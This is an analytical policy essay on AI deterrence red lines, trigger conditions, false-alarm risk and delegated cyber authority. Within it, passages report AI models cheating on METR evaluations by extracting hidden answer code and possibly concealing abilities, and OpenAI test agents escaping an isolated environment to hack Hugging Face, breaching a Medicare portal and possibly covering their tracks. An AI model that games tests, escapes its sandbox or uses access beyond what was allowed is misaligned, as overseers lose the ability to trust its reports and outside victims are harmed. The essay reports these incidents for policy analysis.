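President Obama faced that choice over Syria and took the other course. In August 2012 he said that the large-scale movement or use of chemical weapons there would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would ask Congress to approve it first. Before either chamber voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama accepted the offer. Critics thought he had damaged the credibility of every other American threat. His defenders pointed out that Syria handed over its declared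 stockpile without an American strike, although later chemical attacks showed that the disarmament was incomplete.

Obama kept his discretion, and arguably got a better result than a strike would have. But his commitment made it politically harder to hold back, and a leader who cared more about appearances might have ordered the strike. If he had delegated the response to a commander, there would have been no time for the Russian offer.

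### The case for leaving the line vague

A government can try to avoid both problems by saying that it might act but not exactly when or how. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this kind of strategic ambiguity. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja think a line can be too vague, though, and they reject "AGI" as a threshold because a rival would learn almost nothing from it. They want governments to start with a loose line and clarify it in regular talks.

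The power grid is weak evidence, since rivals may have left it alone for other reasons, including fear of an ordinary war. A better argument for a vague line is that a precise one shows a rival how far it can safely go. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. A vague line makes this riskier for the rival, because it cannot be sure which step will provoke a response. But a cautious leader can also use the vagueness as an excuse to put off a decision at every step.

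Sagan criticised the official American policy of ambiguity, under which the United States refused to say whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. He argued that such a threat deters only if adversaries think the president would feel obliged to carry it out, so it can also leave him feeling bound to do so. Officials also find it hard to stay vague. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that the country would use nuclear weapons against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, which went well beyond the policy.

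Schwartz and Horowitz cite some evidence against Sagan, a 2023 survey experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders for backing down from explicit nuclear threats but not from ambiguous ones. If voters elsewhere react the same way, ambiguity does leave a leader more freedom. It probably also makes threats somewhat less credible, since explicit threats were more convincing in Schwartz and Horowitz's own surveys. Keeping the freedom to do nothing seems wise while nobody knows how fast a recursion would run, and a government that values that freedom should accept the loss of credibility.

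Ambiguity of this kind works only in a government's public statements. An officer with delegated authority, or software running an automatic trigger, needs a definite condition. A government could issue a vague public warning alongside exact private orders, but someone would still have to write down what counts as a rival's breakthrough.

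## What event could serve as the trigger?

Eisenhower's commanders had to recognise an attack on their country or their forces. An officer with orders about a rival's AI would have to recognise something that happens inside a company's computers, and so would a leader who had only announced a red line. A usable line has to meet at least five requirements:

- The rival can see where the line is, and so can stay behind it.
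- The state that drew the line can verify a crossing.
- The crossing comes early enough for a response to work.
- The rival cannot easily disguise a crossing.
- Ordinary business does not cross the line, so a company that only wants to sell software does not provoke an attack.

A nuclear explosion meets all of these requirements except earliness, which a threat to retaliate does not need. A threat to stop an AI project does need an early trigger, but a dangerous project looks much like a commercial one in its early stages. None of the five candidates below meets every requirement.

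| Candidate | Can the rival see the line? | Can the other side verify a crossing? | Early enough? | Hard to disguise? | Clear of ordinary business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, by satellite | Yes, if the limit is low | Partly | No |
| Score on a capability test | Only if everyone agrees how to run the test | Only for models it can use | Uncertain | No | No |
| AI's share of AI research | Only with an agreed method | No | Yes | No | No |
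| Intelligence recursion | Roughly | No | Perhaps not | No | For now |
| Hardened data centres | Yes | Yes, for construction work | Yes | Mostly | No |

### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the most reliable indicator of what a model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between compute and scores on standard tests. They also expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, since large training runs need many chips in large buildings. A developer knows how much compute it is using, so it would know how close it was to a limit.

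Satellites can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only run consumer services. Companies have also been increasing their training compute for years in the normal course of business, so they would eventually cross any fixed limit.

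If the trigger is an unusual jump instead of a fixed limit, a state can avoid setting it off by advancing in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. Delaney gives the example of the United States gradually adding chips and enlarging its training runs. If each run were 20% larger than the one before, none would look alarming, but after 13 increases a run would be more than ten times the size of the first.

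A trigger based only on a jump in compute could also miss a breakthrough entirely. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI itself.

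### A score on a capability test

A test score seems to track the danger more closely, because it measures what a model can do rather than what went into making it. But the score also depends on how the tester runs the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

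If a government had set a red line at 80%, Astra would have crossed it at every level of reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, scoring between 96.7% and 99.9%, but at none with the Standard harness, where it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

A 10% threshold would have avoided this ambiguity for Astra, but probably not for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that changing how the company ran the test tripled Sol's score.

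According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. Analysts who relied on these reports would have overestimated the increase. The increase was still large, since the score with the Standard harness alone rose eightfold between the two models.

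Even an undisputed crossing of the threshold would not have shown that recursive self-improvement had begun. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. It is still exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement.

METR's time horizon is more closely related to AI research because it measures performance on software tasks. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

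METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If the trigger threshold had been 40 hours, a normal working week, Sol would have crossed it under either alternative but not under the standard method. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

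METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. This method was reasonable, but it depended partly on scores that OpenAI had shared with METR, and it would be hard to turn into a rule for an officer to follow.

A rival's intelligence agency would know less than METR did. It could not test a model the company kept private, and a company could make its model look weaker by choosing an unhelpful harness. The model might also hide its abilities. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, and worried that future models might learn to avoid detection.

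### AI's share of AI research

A government could instead measure how much AI has automated research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability tests may not reflect this. Their proposed measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff.

Anthropic put a similar idea into practice in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated how much of its research its AI, Claude, was doing on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of research at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

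In February, a red line at 10% of research would have looked far away, but Claude crossed it within six months. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, which is short of a line at half of all research, but it would have crossed that line if the definition included the level below, "collaborates", since more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. Claude would not have crossed a line that required any fully autonomous research, since Anthropic found none in the areas it measured.

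A foreign government would find these figures very hard to check because Anthropic based them on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A government would have to trust Anthropic's number or steal the records and rate them itself. A company that wanted to stay below the line could describe its AI as collaborating when it was leading.

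The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how fast research is moving. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before.

Anthropic had already set a threshold for the speed of AI progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. It crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it was too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling.

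Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

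Anthropic invited METR in, gave it internal data and let it interview staff, and few outsiders could hope for better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public information would have been even less useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included.

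Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A company with this worry would be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival state.

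### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja favour an intelligence recursion as the trigger. It describes what states fear, and ordinary business does not yet set it off, since humans still direct the research at Anthropic.

The definition requires fully autonomous research, but companies are approaching that gradually, and Delaney calls the line fuzzy and continuous. If AI systems chose and ran all the experiments at a laboratory, and one engineer spent ten seconds approving each, it would be unclear whether this counted as a recursion. The company might keep the engineer because she sometimes catches mistakes, or only to avoid meeting the definition, and an outsider could hardly tell which.

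Full automation may also come too late to be a useful trigger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By November METR had found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed with humans still in control. If a state waited for full autonomy, its rival could build a large lead without ever reaching it.

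A trigger based on recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own, could eventually cover ordinary business. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance the field. If companies build such systems and let them work alone, recursion might become the normal way to develop a product. A government would then have to treat commercial research as a threat or abandon the trigger.

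### Hardened data centres

A state could instead use hardening as the trigger, meaning the protection of a data centre against attack, for instance by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction could take three to five times as long as normal and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A project of that size would be hard to hide and would give other states years of warning.

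Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that states will not build such fortifications. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They acknowledge that rumours of fortification alone could cause alarm.

Hardening is the easiest of the five to see, but it shows nothing about the AI inside, and owners have other reasons to harden their facilities, particularly since Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Satellites cannot detect improved cybersecurity, which might matter just as much to a state planning sabotage.

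Using the hardening of a rival's AI site as the trigger would also push a state to act early. A finished bunker might protect the project from a kinetic attack, so the state would have to strike during construction, perhaps years before the site contained any dangerous AI.

Governments could combine candidate triggers, for example by acting only if satellite images of a new data centre were backed up by a source inside the company. This would offset some of each one's weaknesses, since compute and hardening are visible from outside, while the evidence about research is inside the company. But the source could still misjudge how autonomous the AI was, and waiting for both kinds of evidence would delay the response.

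### Does the line have to be precise?

Several critics of MAIM argued that it could not work without clear thresholds for sabotage. Abecassis of MIRI worried about late responses and salami slicing. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold was more concerned that states cannot see each other's AI development well, and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Events in 2026 have given his warning some support. Mowshowitz writes that even METR's team had not expected AI research to accelerate substantially.

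Hendrycks and Khoja reply that precise lines are not essential, and they defend ambiguity partly by comparison with law. They point out that tax law is one of the few areas of law that avoids vague standards, and they consider it particularly fragile. Presumably they mean that precise rules lead people to stay just inside them. An AI company could likewise stay just under a limit on compute or a test score, which is a good reason not to publish an exact number.

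The comparison with law also has a weakness. A court can hear both sides of a dispute about what is "reasonable" and decide, but no court could do this for two nuclear powers during a crisis. The state that drew the line would therefore also judge whether its rival had crossed it.

A state could also show where its line is by starting with mild attacks on a project. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war. But the rival might miss the message, because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, as Hendrycks and colleagues note.

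Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden jumps make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but a state still needs evidence that a rival has crossed its line, whether that line is vague or precise. Inspections could supply that evidence, but until rivals allow them, Arnold's objection seems the harder one to answer.

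Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing if a leader makes the decision herself, because she can weigh compute, test scores and reports from inside the company. Under pre-delegation, two officers with the same vague orders might reach different conclusions. An automatic trigger would need one number and one method of measuring it. If the trigger had been 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether Astra set it off.

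## How likely is a false alarm?

Even a clear red line will sometimes produce a false alarm, a warning that a rival has crossed it when the rival has not. How far to trust a warning depends partly on the quality of the intelligence and partly on how rare real crossings are. If they are rare enough, most warnings will be false even when the agency issuing them is good at its job.

### Why a good agency can be wrong most of the time

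Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of crossing the line each year. If it does, an intelligence agency detects the crossing 90% of the time. In years when the rival stays behind the line, the agency issues a false warning 5% of the time. Over 1,000 years, the rival would cross the line in 20 and the agency would detect 18 of the crossings. In the other 980 years, it would issue 49 false warnings. Only 18 of its 67 warnings, or about 27%, would be right.

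An agency that detects 90% of crossings sounds more reliable than that. But the quiet years outnumber the dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate in the quiet years produces more warnings than the real crossings do. With the same agency, the value of a warning varies enormously with the underlying risk:

| Chance of a real crossing in a year | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|
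| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |

Nobody knows which row describes AI. Someone who agrees with Christiano that much faster gains are a year or two away would start near the bottom of the table and take a warning seriously, while a sceptic would start near the top and suspect a false alarm.

Checking more often can increase the risk of a false alarm. If the agency checks every month, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the annual risk of a real crossing is 2%, a warning would then be right only about 4% of the time, even if the agency never missed a crossing. To return to one false alarm in 20 years, the agency would have to cut the error rate of each check to about 0.4%.

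The same arithmetic applies to an agency that checks a dozen laboratories once a year. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), at least a dozen US laboratories are developing frontier models, so Chinese analysts have many chances to be wrong.

Real checks are not independent, because one unreliable informant can mislead an agency month after month. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer years, but a repeated warning also adds little evidence to the first.

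A second source helps a great deal if it is separate. If two agencies with these error rates made independent mistakes, their joint warning would be right about 87% of the time, but both would detect only 81% of real crossings. The cyber commander imagined earlier, who could act once two agencies agreed, would therefore need to know where each got its information. If both relied on the same informant, their agreement would be little better evidence than one report.

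### When a doubtful warning is enough

Whether to act on an alarm with a 27% chance of being right also depends on the harm done by responding to a false alarm and by ignoring a real one. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, although most alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying in a real fire could kill them.

Call the cost of acting on a false alarm C_F and the cost of missing a real breakthrough C_M. If the warning has a probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Acting is the better choice only if

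*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

| Missing a breakthrough, compared with acting on a false alarm | Act only if the probability exceeds | Response to a 27% warning |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 90% | Wait |
| Equally bad | 50% | Wait |
| Three times as bad | 25% | Act |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | Act |

Two advisers could therefore read the same report, agree that it is 27% likely to be right, and give opposite advice. The one who recommends sabotage need only believe that a missed breakthrough would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a mistaken attack. Better intelligence might not end the disagreement. If one adviser would act at 10% and the other only at 50%, they will disagree about every warning with a probability between those two figures.

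Writers on AI disagree on this point. The AI Frontiers essay describes a frightened superpower that thinks its rival is about to succeed and must either attack or wait for clearer information. If it expects the rival to dominate it permanently, missing the breakthrough threatens its existence, and even retaliation and escalation may seem less bad.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics who called MAIM's threat unilateral and coercive, expects a much smaller loss from waiting. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", arrive in some fields long before others, and often take years to yield a practical advantage. No single moment would then let one country impose its will on the rest, so a government that waited for better evidence would lose little. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI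 could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which fits both views to some extent. The change was quick, but a foreign government could not have identified any single event as the breakthrough.

Mazarr admits that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden loss might act rashly. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual for now. Delaney estimates that China would probably expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. Both could be right, because Chinese officials could consider that outcome very harmful and still think it is a long way off.

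A leader who treats a missed breakthrough as infinitely bad has a threshold of zero and would have to attack on any rumour. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could also end in catastrophe, so C_F may be enormous too. A leader who counts only one of these dangers has effectively decided before seeing any evidence.

The rule also makes acting look better than it is, because it assumes that acting on a true warning does no harm and always works. If the attack instead causes a loss of C_F whether or not the warning is true, since the rival may retaliate either way, and succeeds four times out of five, the threshold becomes C_F / (0.8 × C_M). If a missed breakthrough is three times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold rises from 25% to about 42%, and a leader who would have acted on the 27% warning should now wait.

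The harm from a mistaken response, C_M, also changes with each rung of the escalation ladder. More spying or a diplomatic protest does little harm if the warning is false, so a weak warning may be enough to justify either. A kinetic attack needs far stronger evidence. A government that delegates authority over several rungs therefore needs a separate standard of proof for each, and it has to estimate C_M before it knows what form the breakthrough will take.

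### How governments misjudged their rivals

In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have its first in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This was a missed alarm, although the American government detected the test soon afterwards. A state that wants to stop an AI project before it succeeds needs to predict when it will succeed, which the CIA failed to do with the Soviet bomb.

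The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in long-range missiles, was a false alarm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Modern War Institute uses Sputnik as an example of how hard it is to gauge a rival's technology. American analysts then forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such forecasts by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs helped correct the estimate. By September 1961 American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was well ahead.

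The analysts had calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and largely assumed that Soviet leaders would build them. Analysts of AI could make the same mistake. In an example from the AI Frontiers essay, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was, by the definitions used here, preventive action on a false alarm. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear part. This estimate contributed to the war, but the United States and its allies found no stockpiles after they invaded. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been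 "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

Both false alarms came after a rival had turned out to be more advanced than expected. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. Sputnik had a similar effect on estimates of Soviet missiles. An agency that has just missed something is likely to accept weaker evidence for its next warning, so its false-alarm rate can rise just when leaders are most nervous.

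Three famous cases cannot show how often such estimates fail, because historians remember the failures and pay little attention to correct estimates. The cases do show that error rates measured in calm periods may be a poor guide to error rates in a crisis.

### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved difficult reasoning problems about as well as the best model OpenAI then sold. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, R1 needed considerably less money and hardware than the leading American models. Technology shares fell sharply. The essay quotes The Cipher Brief, a security news site, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

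R1's developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms, so analysts who judged progress by chips and data centres had reason to miss it. A trigger based on training compute would probably have missed it too.

Many people then overestimated what DeepSeek had achieved. Commentators repeated that it had spent less than $6 million, but that figure came from the company's paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, and covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. OpenAI had also shown a model with similar reasoning skills in September 2024. R1 was good evidence that China was closer than many American officials had thought, but not that it had taken the lead. An officer with orders to act on a "sudden Chinese breakthrough" would have found it hard to tell the difference in the last week of January 2025, when markets were falling and the $6 million figure was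 circulating widely.

DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, which let outsiders test it and correct the first impressions. They could not test a rival's secret model this way. Analysts can disagree about test scores even when a model is public, as they did with GPT-6 Astra.

### Boasts, hidden projects and decoys

Rivals also mislead each other deliberately. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the 1990s, but he stayed vague about it, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him. His vagueness helped convince the United States that he still had the weapons.

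AI companies have commercial reasons to sound impressive. When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerating progress, a foreign analyst could have read this as a warning that recursive self-improvement was near, a legal precaution or a sales pitch. An intelligence agency that is already worried may choose the most alarming reading.

A state that fears sabotage has the opposite incentive, to make its AI look less advanced than it is. The AI Frontiers essay suggests that China might spread false information to do this, which would be rational but dangerous if the United States found out. American analysts who had caught one such lie would start to discount reassuring evidence, even when it was true. Concealment therefore makes missed alarms more likely at first and false alarms more likely after it is discovered.

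Decoys can create a false signal. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed dummy equipment that matches the appearance, radar signature and heat of the real thing, so that the enemy wastes munitions on it. Rehman, in a Modern War Institute essay, expects advanced AI to make such deception much better. It could insert fake images into a satellite feed, feed misleading data to automated detection systems, or imitate people in a chain of command. He is writing about nuclear forces, but the same methods could make a data centre look busier or idler than it is. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could also plant evidence of a breakthrough.

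Rehman thinks so much uncertainty could push states into arms racing and aggressive spying, or make them less willing to strike first because they cannot trust what they see. Uncertainty can only discourage a first strike if someone is free to hesitate. An automatic trigger responds to a false signal the same way as to a true one, so a deceiver only has to learn the trigger condition and imitate it to set off a response.

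### When an accident looks like an attack

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system ran from start to finish. Staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. They knew a good deal about what the intruder had done, but not which model it used or who was behind it, and they reported the case to law enforcement.

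OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability in an environment it had meant to isolate. The models had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The stolen credentials and the thousands of coordinated actions would have looked much the same in a deliberate attempt to cause damage.

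OpenAI had not understood what was happening either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that after an internal investigation the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Only when it heard that Hugging Face had already done so did OpenAI realise that its models were the attackers. If a foreign government had telephoned a few days earlier to ask whether OpenAI was responsible, the company might have honestly but wrongly said no.

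The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to trace what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but did not notify the Australian agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The notice was emailed to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that.

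According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and said its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

Australia is an American ally, and nobody there seems to have suspected the United States of attacking it. But if a Chinese company's agent had entered an American government portal during a crisis over Taiwan, and American officials had noticed at once, they would have seen an intruder from China taking government data and heard nothing from the company for almost three months. Most would probably have taken this for espionage or preparation for an attack. They might also have taken the agent's skill as evidence that China had made an AI breakthrough.

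A claim that an incident was accidental would be difficult to check because the company that runs the AI agents holds the best evidence of what they were doing. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, a Greek account of a Financial Times story, covers an investigation of OpenAI's agents by the forensic firm Asymmetric Security. One of the firm's founders said that the agents behaved in ways usually seen in human attackers and might have been deliberately covering their tracks. Another pointed out that OpenAI has the main access to the records of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI described most of the activity as routine research. A rival government would have to take the company's word or demand records that the company might regard as trade secrets.

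Responsibility can also remain uncertain after a company admits involvement. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The research lab Transluce found further activity on the sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and several states, but could not clearly link all of this to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* (in Russian).

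Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed about the planned US-China incident channel, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The distinction is sensible, but in these cases the victims could not have told an accident from an attack from the intrusion alone.

None of the victims was a rival government with a red line, so the breaches offer no evidence about how such a government would react. The nearest evidence comes from a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it four times that year with different groups, which included current and former American officials. Participants had to advise the president after a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an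 act of war and wanted to move first against possible Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to contain it. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so wrongly blaming China would have meant confronting the country whose help they needed. In the second half of the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control.

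When the participants did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, though a real president might hesitate more. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A government could delegate purely defensive steps like these at far less risk, because a false alarm would cause some disruption at home but no attack on anyone else.

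## Can standing cyber authorities serve as a model?

Since 2018 the US secretary of defense has been able to approve some operations against foreign computer networks without seeking the president's approval each time. The MAIM escalation ladder includes covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks, so these rules are the closest existing precedent for a standing order about a rival's AI. But part of the record is secret, and outsiders know the most important document mainly from officials' descriptions.

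### Obama's directive and its emergency exception

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The National Security Agency refused a request for the text from EPIC (2013), a privacy group. The *Guardian* obtained a copy in June 2013 (Common Dreams, 2013), and the text is now public.

The directive, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, treated spying on computers separately from operations that alter, disrupt or destroy something on another party's network. It called these operations "defensive" if they responded to an imminent threat, an attack or other malicious activity, and "offensive" otherwise. Whatever the label, the president had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property or the economy, serious harm to foreign policy, and significant retaliation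 against the United States.

An interagency working group handled disputed policy questions, and two committees of more senior officials took the ones it could not settle. Officials had to consider the risk of retaliation, the loss of intelligence sources, the stability of the internet and the precedent an operation would set for other countries. Agencies also needed the consent of any country where they expected an operation to have effects, unless the president waived it or the operation was part of an approved military action or self-defence. In 2016, when the military's Cyber Command was preparing to attack Islamic State propaganda online, officials reportedly argued at length about whether to warn the countries that hosted the servers.

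PPD-20 also contained a pre-delegation, and its wording is close to Eisenhower's. The secretary of defense could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" if circumstances left no time to get the president's approval. The conditions were strict:

- The action had to prevent imminent loss of life, or lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions.
- Ordinary network defence and law enforcement could not deal with the threat in time.
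- The action had to be non-lethal, and no larger or longer than necessary.
- It could not be reasonably likely to have significant consequences.
- The secretary had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

Eisenhower's commanders could respond to a huge threat with nuclear weapons. PPD-20 required a grave threat but allowed only responses that would probably do little harm.

### What is known of NSPM-13

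President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The government has not published the full text, and Congress waited more than 17 months to see it. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* quotes the Defense Department's general counsel as saying that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for the text, said after reading it that he was more confident the necessary checks were in place.

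In 2022 the co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber strategy, described it similarly in a letter to President Biden. They wrote that several departments could use the new process but that its main purpose was delegation to the secretary of defense, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*. None of these descriptions explains what "well-defined" means in practice. Outsiders do not know which countries the authorities cover, how much damage they allow, or when the secretary must go back to the president.

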